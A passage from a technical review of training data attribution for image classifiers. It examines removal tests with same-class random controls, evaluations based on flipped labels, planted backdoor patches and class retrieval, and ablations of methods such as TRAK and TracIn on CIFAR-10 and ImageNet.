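These results don't directly contradict those of Singla and colleagues. The neighbors came from CLIP's own features, and on CIFAR-10, features from the network being explained did worse than MoCo's. MS COCO captions also have no classes, so the candidates could not be restricted to one label. CLIP learns to connect pictures with words, and pairs that share a phrase can teach it that connection even when the pictures look different. Every picture in an ImageNet class has the same label, so their relative influence depends more on visual similarity. The CLIP experiment therefore shows that similarity can miss the most influential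 training examples, but not how often this happens in an ImageNet classifier.

### Random removal within the class

Removing random images is the natural control, but the result depends on which images they are drawn from. One hundred images are 0.008% of ImageNet and about 8% of a class with 1,300 training images. A random draw of 100 from the whole dataset contains on average only 0.1 images with the query's label, and about 90% of such draws contain none. Beating this control shows little more than that a method can find the right class, which a score based on the label alone could also do.

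The control should therefore remove k random images from the query's own class. Shrinking a class affects predictions regardless of which images are removed, because a classifier learns how common each class is. If its probabilities follow the class frequencies exactly, cutting a class from 1,300 images to 1,200 lowers the log-odds of that class by ln(1,300/1,200), or 0.08. The table gives this effect for several removals.

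| Images removed | Share of ImageNet | Share of a class of 1,300 | Fall in log-odds from class size alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.001% | 1.2% | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.008% | 7.7% | 0.08 |
| 130 | 0.010% | 10% | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.078% | 77% | 1.47 |

Removing 1,000 images leaves less than a quarter of an ImageNet class, and the smallest classes have fewer than 1,000 images. Many predictions would probably flip after such a large removal, whichever ranking was used. On CIFAR-10, removing 1,280 of a class's 5,000 images lowers the log-odds by only 0.30, so the largest removals on the two datasets aren't comparable.

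Singla and colleagues' published removal curves don't include a control that removes random images from the same class. Their smaller sets are still hard to explain by class size, since a fall of 0.11 flips only queries already close to the boundary. Some of the 30 queries may have been that close, because the only requirement was that most of four models classified them correctly. Ilyas and colleagues included the same-class control on CIFAR-10, and it was among the rankings that needed over 600 images removed to flip 20% of the queries.

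Removing random images measures the effect of shrinking the class, which can then be subtracted. Suppose the average margin is 3.0 with the full dataset, 2.8 after removing 100 random images from the class, and 1.9 after removing a method's 100 top-ranked images. The margin falls by 1.1 in the last case, but 0.2 of that comes from shrinking the class, so 0.9 is due to the choice of images.

*Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) similarly reports removal effects for image generators, and compares them with a random-removal control, which changed the regenerated images by about 2% to 3%. The paper reports both how reliably a method's effect can be distinguished from the control and how large the effect is, since even a small effect can be reliably distinguishable. Its standard test removes the top 2% of the training set. That is 1,000 images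 on CIFAR-10 but would be about 25,600 on ImageNet, equivalent to twenty classes, so a percentage chosen for one dataset can't simply be reused for the other.

### The same restriction for every method

*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) applied the same-class restriction to every method it compared, including random removal. It did so because some methods favor images from the query's class more than others do. Without the restriction, a method could outperform the others just by picking more of those images.

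They also introduced a new score for a set of training images S, based on how much less certain the model would be about the query without them:

information loss of S = ½ ln(variance without S / variance with all images)

The variance measures uncertainty about the model's output for the query and is calculated from a linear approximation like TRAK's. If leaving out S doubles the variance, the information loss is 0.35. The method builds S one image at a time and accounts for the images already chosen, so it doesn't treat near-duplicates as independent.

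Tailor and colleagues removed between 200 and 1,200 training images for each of 100 CIFAR-10 queries and retrained a ResNet-9. Removing the images ranked highest by their scores flipped the most predictions at every removal size. TRAK came very close, although it used only one model. Random removal drew from the same class, so class size can't explain the result. Ranking by similarity in the classifier's own features did less well than TRAK. Tailor and colleagues did not test MoCo features, so it is unclear whether Singla and colleagues' ranking would keep its lead over TRAK if both chose from the same images.

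Tailor and colleagues tuned a noise setting in their own scores on a smaller version of the same test, using separate queries, which favors those scores. They also counted a query as flipped from the first removal size at which the retrained model got it wrong, which raises all the curves. If each retraining had a 5% chance of an unrelated error, six sizes would flip 26% of the queries by chance. Retraining from the same initial weights and in the same data order should reduce such errors. They affect random removal equally, so the gap between a method's curve and the random-removal curve is more informative than the height of the method's curve.

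The variance in their formula doesn't depend on the training labels. Labels matter only because the researchers restrict the candidates to the query's class. With that restriction, removing the images ranked highest by a score that ignores labels can flip many predictions. This fits the explanation that thinning out the training images near the query is enough to change its prediction.

Tailor and colleagues caution that restricting removal to one class may itself amplify the effect. In the imaginary vote, if we remove 150 of the 300 nearby images in proportion to their labels, 100 canoe and 50 paddle images remain, and "canoe" still wins. If all 150 come from the canoe images, only 50 of those remain against 100 paddle images, and the prediction flips. The restriction makes the comparison between methods fairer, but it also produces more flips than each method's unrestricted ranking would.

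## Tests with an answer known in advance

The removal test takes many training runs because nobody knows beforehand which training images a prediction depends on. Researchers can avoid most of this retraining by giving some training images wrong labels or stamping a pattern on them, since a good attribution method should be able to find those images. In other tests, they leave the images unchanged and assume part of the answer, for example that the top-ranked image belongs to the query's class.

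Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues (2024) collected such tests in a software toolkit, *quanda*, and tried it on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes and 100,000 small training images. They made two altered versions of the dataset and fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on each. In the first version, 30% of the images have wrong labels. In the second, 20% of the pomegranate images have a yellow box added, 200 panda sketches are labelled "basketball", all cat classes are merged into one class, and all dog classes are merged into another. Five tests needed only these two trained networks, whereas the usual LDS protocol needs 500.

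The quanda toolkit's comparison included TRAK, TracIn and influence functions with Arnoldi iteration. TRAK used one model and the other two used only the last layer, so the resulting chart is more useful as an illustration of the toolkit than as a ranking of the methods. The ready-made image tests in quanda's current documentation cover MNIST, CIFAR-10 and AWA2 (animal photographs), but not ImageNet or Tiny ImageNet.

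### Flipped labels

The test for flipped labels has four steps.

1. Give a random share of the training images wrong labels, and keep a list of them.
2. Train a model on the altered dataset.
3. Compute each training image's self-influence.
4. Rank the images by self-influence and check how near the top the flipped ones are.

When an image's label is flipped to a random wrong class, the other training images rarely support the new label, so a model has to learn it from the image itself. Flipped images therefore have high memorization values and should also have high self-influence. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen flipped image ranks above a randomly chosen clean one by self-influence. A random ranking would give an AUC of about 0.5.

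In *dattri*, Deng and colleagues ran this test on 5,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Most methods beat chance on MNIST, and some scored close to 1. With a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, only TRAK beat chance. Cosine similarity between gradients could not beat chance on either dataset, because the cosine of any gradient with itself is 1, so every image gets the same score.

A ranking with a high AUC can still require a lot of checking by hand. Suppose 1% of ImageNet's training labels are wrong, and a ranking puts 90% of the errors somewhere in its top tenth. The AUC is then about 0.90, but that tenth contains 128,000 images, and only 9% of them have a wrong label.

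The larger problem is that the test measures only each image's effect on itself. A score could equal an image's training loss when the query is that same image, and zero for every other query. It would probably find flipped labels well, since models fit them poorly, but it would contain no information about validation images. Sorting by training loss is therefore the obvious control. The toolkit by Bareeva and colleagues can also rank training images by their combined attributions over many test images. This variant depends on influence between different images, but only on the total.

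Flipped labels may be easier to detect in the Tiny ImageNet version of the test because the ResNet-18 was pretrained on ImageNet. Tiny ImageNet's pictures come from ImageNet, so the pretraining probably included many of them with their original labels. A flipped label contradicts that earlier training, which should make it stand out more than it would in a network trained from scratch.

### Natural label errors

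Random flips also differ from the errors people make. A random flip might label a kayak "espresso", while a person might label it "canoe" and make the same mistake with many other kayaks. A ranking by self-influence would miss such repeated errors. Some of Feldman and Zhang's most memorized images are mislabeled, so some natural errors do rank high, but this doesn't show what share of them do.

Measuring that share would require experts to check the labels of a random sample of ImageNet training images and then look up where the errors fall in the ranking. The sample should include classes like "canoe", where the errors are systematic.

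The 797 validation images with a differently labeled copy in the training set would allow another natural test. When the validation image is the query, a correct method should nearly always give the training copy a negative score. This test requires no altered data or retraining. It would test influence on a separate validation image, and it would also check the sign of the score, which LDS can't confirm.

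### Backdoors and other planted cues

A backdoor is a planted pattern that makes a model give a chosen wrong label. Tailor and colleagues put backdoors into CIFAR-10 by stamping a 3 × 3 black-and-white pattern on the corner of 50 training images from each class, 1% of the dataset. Each class had its own pattern. They labeled each stamped image as the next class, so stamped cats were labeled "deer". The trained ResNet-9 gave stamped test images the planted label almost every time and was as accurate as before on clean ones.

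The right answer for a stamped test cat is the set of 50 stamped training cats. Recall at 50 is the share of those 50 that appear among the 50 top-ranked images. The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first stamped cat in the ranking, so it is 1/3 if that image comes third. The table gives averages over 100 queries.

| Ranking | Recall at 50 | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
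| Information loss (their method) | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Similarity in the classifier's own features | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| Influence function with EK-FAC | 0.058 | 0.504 |
| TracIn, last checkpoint only | 0.010 | 0.217 |
| TRAK | 0.009 | 0.189 |
| Random | 0.011 | 0.045 |

A random draw from all 50,000 training images would have a recall of only 0.001. The reported 0.011 fits a random draw from the 5,000 images with one label, so the label alone can't explain the high scores. TRAK's reciprocal rank is above chance but its recall isn't, so it often ranks one stamped image fairly high but misses the rest.

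TRAK did better than this kind of similarity in the same paper's removal test. The order may reverse here because the stamped images are interchangeable. Each would have a leave-one-out effect close to zero, so a method that estimated this effect perfectly could fail the test. TRAK also gives little weight to images that the model fits confidently, which probably include the stamped ones. Retraining without one stamped image, and then without all 50, would show whether the individual effects are that small.

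The planted pattern also has a much stronger and more consistent effect than ordinary training images. It covers nine of an image's 1,024 pixels, looks the same every time and nearly always decides the label, so it probably dominates the network's features. A canoe prediction may instead depend on hundreds of photographs that share no single mark and each contribute a little. Finding the stamped cats is therefore good evidence that a method can trace one strong common cause, but weak evidence that it can find the images behind the canoe prediction.

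The yellow box on the pomegranates is a milder planted change because the labels stay correct and the network can still recognize the fruit without the box. A tester has to check that the network relies on the box at all, so Bareeva and colleagues let users exclude queries where the network probably doesn't rely on it, which can leave few queries. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) had only 72 usable queries, compared with 4,000 for its other tests, because the network was robust to the planted change.

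### Retrieving the same class

In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) proposed a test that needs no planted data. For each query, it checks whether the top-ranked training image has the label that the model predicts. They argue that users may find an explanation implausible and stop trusting the model if it supports the prediction "cat" with a picture of a dog. They don't claim that the image with the largest counterfactual effect must come from the predicted class.

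With a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the cosine similarity between loss gradients passed for 99% of queries. Similarity in the last hidden layer passed for 78%, the plain dot product of gradients for 71%, and influence functions for 10%, the rate expected by chance. Hanawa and colleagues found that a few training images with very large gradients topped the influence ranking for many queries, regardless of class. Dividing out the size of the gradients raised the success rate of influence functions on MNIST from 9% to 82%. On CIFAR-10 the rate only reached 12%, so large gradients can't fully explain the failures there.

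The success of the gradient cosine owes much to the labels. For an image in a logistic regression, let x be the list of inputs and r the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer (1 for the image's label and 0 for every other class). Hanawa and colleagues show that

gradient cosine = cos(r, r′) × cos(x, x′)

where the primes mark the training image. Suppose the classes are canoe, paddle and speedboat, in that order.

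| Image | Label used | Probabilities | r | Cosine with the query's r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | canoe | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | −0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1 |
| Training image A | canoe | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | −0.4, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.89 |
| Training image B | paddle | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.6, −0.7, 0.1 | −0.89 |

The cosine between two images with the same label is always at least zero, because their r lists have the same signs. If x holds pixel values, which are never negative, image B gets a negative score even if it looks exactly like the query.

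This works even with an untrained model. If all the model's weights are zero, every class gets the same probability, so the cosine between the r lists is exactly 1 for images with the same label and −1/999 for any other pair on ImageNet. The top-ranked image therefore always shares the query's label. This may help explain why *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* obtained useful scores from untrained networks. Similarly, Hanawa and colleagues found that the gradient cosine had a success rate that rounds to 100% on CIFAR-10 with a logistic regression that was only 35% accurate.

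### Retrieving the same hidden subclass

Hanawa and colleagues randomly merged the original classes into two new ones and trained a model on the new labels, so that matching labels would not be enough to pass the test. For a correctly classified query, the top-ranked training image should come from the query's original class. If the new class "A" covers cats, frogs, ships and two other classes, a randomly chosen image labeled "A" is right for a cat query only about a fifth of the time. Ranking by cos(r, r′) alone did no better than chance.

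Averaged over image, text and table datasets, the gradient cosine passed this test for 75% of queries, compared with nearly 100% on the class test. The distance between raw inputs, which uses neither the labels nor the model, passed for 64%, about the same as similarity in the last hidden layer. A method can therefore pass just by picking training examples that resemble the query. This is less of a problem with photographs, because raw pixels are a poor guide to what a photograph shows.

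The merged cats and dogs in Tiny ImageNet raise a different concern, because the ResNet-18 had already trained on ImageNet, where each breed has its own label. A ranking by its features could therefore find the right breed even if fine-tuning on the merged labels never required the distinction.

*Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* compared several methods on these tests. Its own method, DualView, fits a support vector machine to the network's last-layer features and divides the network's output among the training images. The representer points method also does this, using the training images' last-layer features and the gradient of their loss. The table gives results for CIFAR-10. In the column for wrong labels, scores range from 0 for the worst possible ranking to 1 for a perfect one.

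| Ranking | Wrong labels | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function, last layer | 0.907 | 0.835 | 0.480 |
| DualView | 0.826 | 0.868 | 0.486 |
| Representer points | 0.532 | 0.614 | 0.358 |
| Similarity of projected gradients | 0.276 | 0.868 | 0.841 |
| Random | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The method that is best at finding wrong labels is mediocre on the subclass test. The best method on that test does worse than chance at finding wrong labels. The contrast is larger on MNIST, where influence functions scored 0.991 on wrong labels and 0.107 on the class test, while the similarity of unprojected gradients scored 0.030 and 0.979. The ranking that scored 0.030 is still informative, because reversing it would give 0.970.

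Two methods have the same class score of 0.868, probably because both always choose an image from the class the network predicts, and the network is right for 86.8% of the queries. If so, the class test can't distinguish between them, although their subclass scores are far apart.

### When the marked source is not the cause

The class tests assume that training images in the same category as the query influence the model's output on it. Park and colleagues removed texts from a language model's training set and found that the measured effect can be far from what such an assumption predicts. Fact tracing uses a question about a fact as the query, and annotations mark the training texts that state the fact. Researchers score a method by whether it ranks these texts first, using the same measures as for backdoors.

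Retraining without the marked texts lowered accuracy on the questions by 12%, while retraining without the texts that TRAK ranked highest lowered it by 34%. A method that ranked every marked text first would get a perfect retrieval score, even though removing those texts lowered accuracy less than removing TRAK's choices.

The model may have inferred some facts from texts that mention them only indirectly, or learned them in earlier training. Part of the gap could also come from the number of texts removed, since few texts state any given fact outright, while a tester can remove as many top-ranked texts as they want. Either way, the annotations are a poor substitute for the counterfactual effect. They identify texts where a person would look up the fact, which helps with citing a source but doesn't establish which texts the model learned it from.

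quanda now includes retrieval tests for fact tracing, along with one that measures an effect. It takes a single training step on the retrieved texts and records how much the probability of the right answer changes. This avoids relying on the annotations, but it measures the effect of extra training on a finished model, not of leaving the texts out from the start.

### What the tests can catch

These tests are most useful for finding broken methods before anyone retrains a model to check attributions. The class test needs only a trained network and its attribution scores. A flipped-label or backdoor test on ImageNet needs one additional training run, which takes about 35 minutes on one A100 with Park and colleagues' small network. If a software error stored the scores in a different order from the images, the top-ranked ImageNet image would share the query's class in only about 1 in 1,000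 queries, so 100 queries would be enough to reveal the error. An accidental sign change would be just as quick to detect.

A failed test needs explaining, because the method may estimate something other than what the test checks, as TRAK may do with interchangeable backdoor images. A pass rules out only the faults that the test can detect. A method that finds flipped labels, stamped cats and images of the right class could still misrank the training images for a kayak that the model calls "canoe". Checking that ranking requires removing images and retraining.

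## Which ablations show what an attribution score rests on

Retraining can show that a method's scores predict something about a classifier, but not which information makes them predictive. A method with an LDS of 0.19 on ImageNet might capture what the trained network learned from each image. It might also do little more than separate the query's class from the other 999, or pick out similar-looking images that any network would find. An ablation changes one part of the method, or removes one source of information, and measures the LDS again. If the LDS hardly changes, the method didn't need that part or that information.

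### The parts of TRAK

Park and colleagues varied TRAK's parts separately. One experiment on CIFAR-10 stopped training early, with 100 networks and 1,000 projected dimensions throughout.

| Epochs of training | LDS | Share of the last value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 32% |
| 5 | 0.204 | 66% |
| 10 | 0.265 | 86% |
| 15 | 0.293 | 95% |
| 25 | 0.308 | 100% |

The images, labels and architecture are the same in every row, so they can't account for the whole LDS. What the networks learn after the first epoch triples it. The gains shrink quickly, though, and networks trained for 15 epochs are nearly as useful for attribution as those trained for 25.

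Another experiment tested whether TRAK needs many independent training runs. Every setup used 100 sets of 4,000-dimensional gradients, but those with fewer runs took several checkpoints from each run. The LDS was 0.355 with 100 separate runs, 0.350 with ten and 0.329 with five, so most of the benefit of a large ensemble doesn't depend on having 100 different seeds. Averaging over checkpoints probably cancels much of the noise from the random projections but leaves the noise from the seed, which would explain the small drop in LDS.

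If this carried over to ImageNet, five runs of the small ResNet-18 would need about an hour and a half of training instead of 29 hours. Computing and projecting 100 sets of gradients would still take about 20 hours, so the total would fall from 49 hours to a little over 21.

*Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from ImageNet on how much the matrix inverse in TRAK's formula contributes. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on 50,000 ImageNet images, then computed TracIn and TRAK scores from projected gradients at the final checkpoint. Their versions of the two methods differ mainly by the matrix inverse, so comparing them amounts to an ablation of it. The inverse raised the LDS from 0.114 to 0.169 for the ResNet-18 and from 0.097 to 0.148 for the transformer. About a third of TRAK's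 LDS therefore came from this curvature correction. The comparison slightly favors TRAK, because the researchers tried five damping values for it and TracIn has no such setting.

### The last layer and the others

Many methods use gradients from the last layer only, because it is small and easy to handle. Feldman and Zhang tested on CIFAR-100 whether this layer is enough to study memorization. They trained a network on the full dataset, froze every layer except the last, and retrained that layer on random subsets. They found 38 memorized images, compared with 18,099 when they trained whole networks on the subsets.

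The frozen layers had already learned from all 50,000 images, so an image could still influence the features when a subset left it out. Retraining only the last layer is therefore not a valid substitute for retraining the whole network. A last-layer influence function estimates roughly what last-layer retraining would do, so it probably misses most of the same influence. The influence function in Park and colleagues' ImageNet comparison used only the last layer, and its LDS of 0.037 may be due as much to leaving out the other layers as to the formula.

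Weighting all layers equally isn't ideal either, because some layers give much noisier scores than others. Suppose two layers measure the same true effect of size 1, with noise variances of 1 and 9. The first layer alone has a signal-to-noise ratio of 1. Adding the two scores doubles the signal but raises the noise's standard deviation to √10, so the ratio falls to 0.63. Weighting each layer by the inverse of its noise variance (1 and 1/9) gives a ratio of 1.05, slightly better than the first layer alone.

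Li and colleagues learn such weights without retraining models on subsets.

1. For each query and training image, compute a separate score from each layer or other group of parameters.
2. Add up these scores, giving each group a weight that is never negative.
3. Average the k highest totals for the query, and divide by the overall size of all its totals (the square root of the sum of their squares).
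4. Adjust the weights to make this ratio as large as possible over many queries.

The method assumes that most training images have almost no effect on a given query, so the overall size of the scores mostly reflects noise. A high ratio means the top scores stand out from this noise. For the ImageNet experiments, the researchers learned the weights on 1,000 extra training images and measured LDS on 1,000 validation images.

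| Network | Method | LDS with equal weights | LDS with learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | TracIn | 0.114 | 0.239 |
| ResNet-18 | TRAK | 0.169 | 0.233 |
| ViT-B/16 | TracIn | 0.097 | 0.176 |
| ViT-B/16 | TRAK | 0.148 | 0.167 |

The 95% intervals are between ±0.009 and ±0.013. Learned weights more than double the LDS of TracIn on the ResNet-18, and TRAK no longer leads on either network. The matrix inverse may therefore have helped mainly by rebalancing the layers, which a short list of weights does at least as well. These values aren't comparable with TRAK's 0.188 on the whole of ImageNet, because each image matters more in a training set of 50,000, which has only about 50 images per class.

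The learned weights also helped find wrong labels, so the gain isn't specific to LDS. The researchers gave 10% of the training images wrong labels, and the learned weights raised TRAK's AUC for finding them from 0.60 to 0.68 on the ResNet-18.

Not every reweighting helps. In an ablation of the learning objective on an image generator trained on paintings, the full objective raised TracIn's LDS from 0.176 to 0.220, while the objective without the division in step 3 lowered it to 0.069.

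Li and colleagues argue that the weights reflect a stable property of the network. The best evidence for this is that weights learned on the paintings raised the LDS on a set of cartoon images for all five methods tested, and weights learned on the cartoons did the same for the paintings. Weights learned in different settings for image generators also had an average cosine similarity of 0.845. This is weaker evidence because the weights can't be negative, and even two lists of independent random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75.

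### Scores from untrained networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing from the training set. If attribution scores computed from it do as well as those from a trained network, they must depend on the images, the labels and the architecture.

*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* tested attribution methods using random model weights, for a logistic regression and a small network on MNIST and for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-2. TRAK's LDS was clearly above zero and rose as the ensemble grew. TRAK also beat chance at finding flipped labels. Influence functions and TracIn beat chance by less, and representer points were close to chance.

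An untrained logistic regression already supplies most of what TRAK uses, which follows almost directly from the formula. With two classes, the gradient of the margin is the list of pixel values (up to sign), whatever the weights are, so training affects TRAK only through the factor 1 − p. With ten classes, as in MNIST, training also affects how the gradient is split among the wrong classes.

The ResNet-9 result is more informative because the model's gradients depend on random features, although similar images still tend to have similar features.

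The paper also computed TRAK scores from GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning on WikiText-2. When tested against fine-tuned models, the scores computed before fine-tuning had an LDS of 0.182, and those computed after had an LDS of 0.161. GPT-2 had already learned a great deal from other text, so the model before fine-tuning isn't an untrained control. The result still shows that a score can predict the effects of fine-tuning data without using anything learned during fine-tuning.

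On ImageNet, computing the control's scores would require no training. Computing gradients for 100 untrained ResNet-18s would take about 20 hours on one A100, and the test could reuse existing retrained models. If the untrained networks reached an LDS of 0.10, for example, TRAK's 0.188 would look like much weaker evidence about what the classifier had learned.

### Scores from other networks

Attribution scores may also not depend on the particular network they are supposed to explain. Researchers test this by computing scores from one network and checking whether those scores predict another network's outputs.

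Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, did so for ResNets of very different widths. They computed TRAK scores from each size and tested all of them against retrained models of the largest size, which had about 100 million parameters for ImageNet. The LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19, even with networks 1,000 times smaller. On CIFAR-10 it dropped sharply only beyond that ratio. (The text gives these datasets, while the caption of the plot names CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.)

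If "1,000 times smaller" refers to parameters, the small ImageNet networks had about 100,000. A last layer that connects 100 features to 1,000 classes would use all of them, so such a network can't be very accurate. The low accuracy may not matter much, because in the same paper's language model experiments, small models often predicted how changing the training data would affect a large one, even on tasks where the small models did no better than guessing.

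According to *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, the architecture of the network that supplies the attribution scores matters more than its size. The table gives the paper's results on CIFAR-2, where TRAK scores from other networks were used to explain a ResNet-9.

| Network behind the scores | Size relative to the ResNet-9 | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | 1 | 0.324 |
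| Wider ResNet-9 | 1.57 | 0.324 |
| Narrower ResNet-9 | 0.25 | 0.284 |
| Deeper ResNet-9 | 2.28 | 0.277 |
| TinyResNet (one stage removed) | 0.015 | 0.212 |
| Plain convolutional network | 0.055 | 0.137 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.099 |
| Logistic regression | 0.0013 | 0.054 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.041 | 0.052 |

The ResNet-18 did surprisingly badly. The deeper ResNet-9 is nearly as large and did far better with the same number of projected dimensions, so size can't be the reason. Training the substitute networks to copy the ResNet-9's outputs hardly helped, and the ResNet-18's score rose only to 0.105. Apparently, two networks can produce similar outputs even when attributions based on their gradients identify different training images.

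The logistic regression works directly on pixels, yet it keeps a sixth of the LDS. That much of the score needs no learned features.

These findings are compatible because Khaddaj and colleagues changed the width of the networks but kept the general design. They conclude that training data influences small and large models in similar ways. Another possible explanation is that current scores capture only coarse information that even a poor network can supply, such as which images belong to the query's class. An LDS of 0.21 corresponds to only about 4% of the variance in the ranks, so there is a lot that neither the small nor the large networks predict. Khaddaj and colleagues caution that better attribution methods might depend more on model size.

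### The class-only control

Using the crude method from the discussion of LDS as a control would help to decide between these explanations. It scores every training image of the query's class 1 and every other image 0, so its prediction for a subset is the number of images from that class. Subsets with more "canoe" images should give slightly higher margins for "canoe" queries, so the control can have an LDS above zero even though it gives every canoe image the same score.

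Class size alone accounts for part of this effect. The table gives an estimate of that part, based on the same assumption as for the removal test, that probabilities follow class frequencies.

| Training set | Images per class | In a random half | Spread in log-odds from class size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 2,500 ± 34 | 0.015 |
| ImageNet | 1,281 | 640 ± 18 | 0.028 |
| 50,000 ImageNet images | 50 | 25 ± 3.5 | 0.14 |

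If the averaged margins of an ImageNet query vary between subsets with a standard deviation of 0.3, class size would give the control a correlation of 0.028/0.3, or 0.09, which is half of TRAK's LDS. The spread in class size is five times as large for the 50,000-image training set that Li and colleagues used, so the control could score considerably higher there. Of the three datasets, CIFAR-10 is the least affected by class size.

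Images of the query's class also teach the network what the class looks like, and the control gets credit for that too. In the earlier example of this crude method, the effects within the class had a mean and a standard deviation of 1, and no other image had any effect. A more realistic case would include many small effects from other classes. If these average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.1, the correlation between the control's scores and the true effects is

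1/√(1 + 1 + 999 × 0.1²) = 0.29

The first 1 under the root comes from the class average, the second from differences within the class, and the last term from the other 999 classes. With five seeds and the seed noise of the median CIFAR-10 query, the control would have an LDS of about 0.21. These effect sizes are invented, and the control's real LDS could be much lower. Still, an LDS of 0.188 is not, by itself, evidence that TRAK can rank the images within a class.

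Neither Park and colleagues nor Li and colleagues list this control among their baselines. Anyone who has kept the retrained models' margins and the list of images in each subset can compute it without training more models, by counting the images of each class in each subset and correlating the counts with the margins.

A stricter version replaces each of the method's scores with the average score of its class. This keeps class-level information, such as the tendency of "paddle" images to count against a "canoe" query, but removes all differences between images of the same class. If the LDS stays at 0.188, the individual scores do not improve the LDS beyond what the class averages achieve. If it falls to 0.05, most of the LDS depends on differences within classes.

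Another option is to draw subsets that contain exactly half of every class. The class-only control then makes the same prediction for every subset, so it can't get a positive LDS. This requires retraining models on the new subsets, but it removes class size from the comparison for every method at once. It controls for class in LDS, as removing random images of the query's class does in the removal test.

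### Tuning on the test score

TRAK's last step sets small scores to zero, and Park and colleagues choose the cutoff that gives the highest LDS. This is harmless only if they choose it on different models from those used in the final test. From their description, they seem to tune it on the models that also supply the gradients. Each of these was trained on its own random subset, so the cutoff can be tuned on them without using the test models.

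Tuning on the test models can produce a positive LDS even when the settings being tuned have no predictive value. If someone tries ten useless, unrelated settings on 100 subsets and keeps the best one for each query, the selected correlations average 0.15, because chance alone moves each correlation by about 0.1. Averaging over 2,000 queries doesn't remove this error, because the best setting is chosen separately for each query. Neighboring cutoffs give similar scores, so tuning the cutoff would inflate the LDS by less than this, but even a smaller error can matter when the LDS is only 0.188.

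Choosing one setting for all queries inflates the LDS much less than choosing a setting for each query. The average LDS over 2,000 queries has a standard error of about 0.003, so picking the best of ten equally good settings would raise it by at most about 0.005 by chance.

The learned layer weights are an intermediate case. Li and colleagues learn the weights without using LDS, and they use separate images for model training, weight learning and evaluation. They also search over ten values of k and ten strengths of a penalty on the weights, but they name no separate data for choosing among these 100 combinations. If they chose the combination with the highest final LDS, luck could have raised that score by up to about 0.013. That could explain much of the smallest gain in their ImageNet table, from 0.148 to 0.167, but only about a tenth of the largest, from 0.114 to 0.239.

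To find wrong labels, the same paper divides each image's self-influence by the sum of the highest scores. It uses the top 10 scores for the ResNet-18 and the top 100 for the transformer because these worked best on that task, so the AUC values are probably a little too high.

Tuning and testing stay separate if the retrained models are split by subset, for example 50 subsets for tuning and 50 for testing, and each uses different queries. All the models trained on one subset have to stay on the same side of the split, because otherwise the tuning would already use the average margins that the attribution scores are supposed to predict in the test.

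### Choices that theory doesn't support

The choices that a method's derivation supports don't always work best in experiments. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* reports that theoretically unjustified choices did best on image generators. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, and their loss measures the distance between the noise they predict and the actual noise. TRAK would normally use the gradient of this loss. A variant called D-TRAK instead uses the gradient of the squared size of the predicted noise, without comparing it to the actual noise.

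Li and colleagues compared the two on four image datasets, with the loss as the output to predict. D-TRAK had the higher LDS on all four. The smallest gain was from 0.085 to 0.102, on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, and the largest from 0.107 to 0.339, on a set of artificial Pokémon pictures.

A high LDS therefore doesn't confirm the reasoning behind a method. The gradient of the loss may give poor scores once a network fits its training images well, possibly because little loss remains. For an ImageNet classifier, the corresponding ablation would compute scores from the gradient of another output, such as the raw output for the query's label, and test them against the margin as before. It should also use separate tuning models, since trying many outputs and reporting the best is another form of tuning.

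### A minimum set of ablations

The ablations in the table require very different amounts of compute. The class-only control takes seconds once the retrained models exist, while changing the network used to compute the scores may require training a new ensemble.

| Ablation | Explanation it can rule out | Tested on ImageNet? |
|---|---|---|
| Give every image of the query's class the same score | The method only finds the right class | Not among the baselines of Park and colleagues or Li and colleagues |
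| Compute scores from untrained networks | The scores rest on pixels, labels and architecture | MNIST and CIFAR-2 in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* |
| Compute scores from a different network | The scores would be the same for any network | Yes, across widths (Khaddaj and colleagues); across architectures on CIFAR-2 |
| Leave out the matrix inverse | Plain gradient similarity does just as well | On 50,000 images (Li and colleagues) |
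| Change the weights of the layers | The result depends on how the method combines layers | On 50,000 images (Li and colleagues) |
| Replace separate training runs with checkpoints | The ensemble works only with many seeds | CIFAR-10 in Park and colleagues |
| Tune and test on separate retrained models | The LDS comes from fitting the test | Li and colleagues separate the weight learning, but name no separate data for the search over settings |
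| Remove random images of the query's class | Predictions flip because the class shrinks | CIFAR-10 in Ilyas and colleagues and in Tailor and colleagues |
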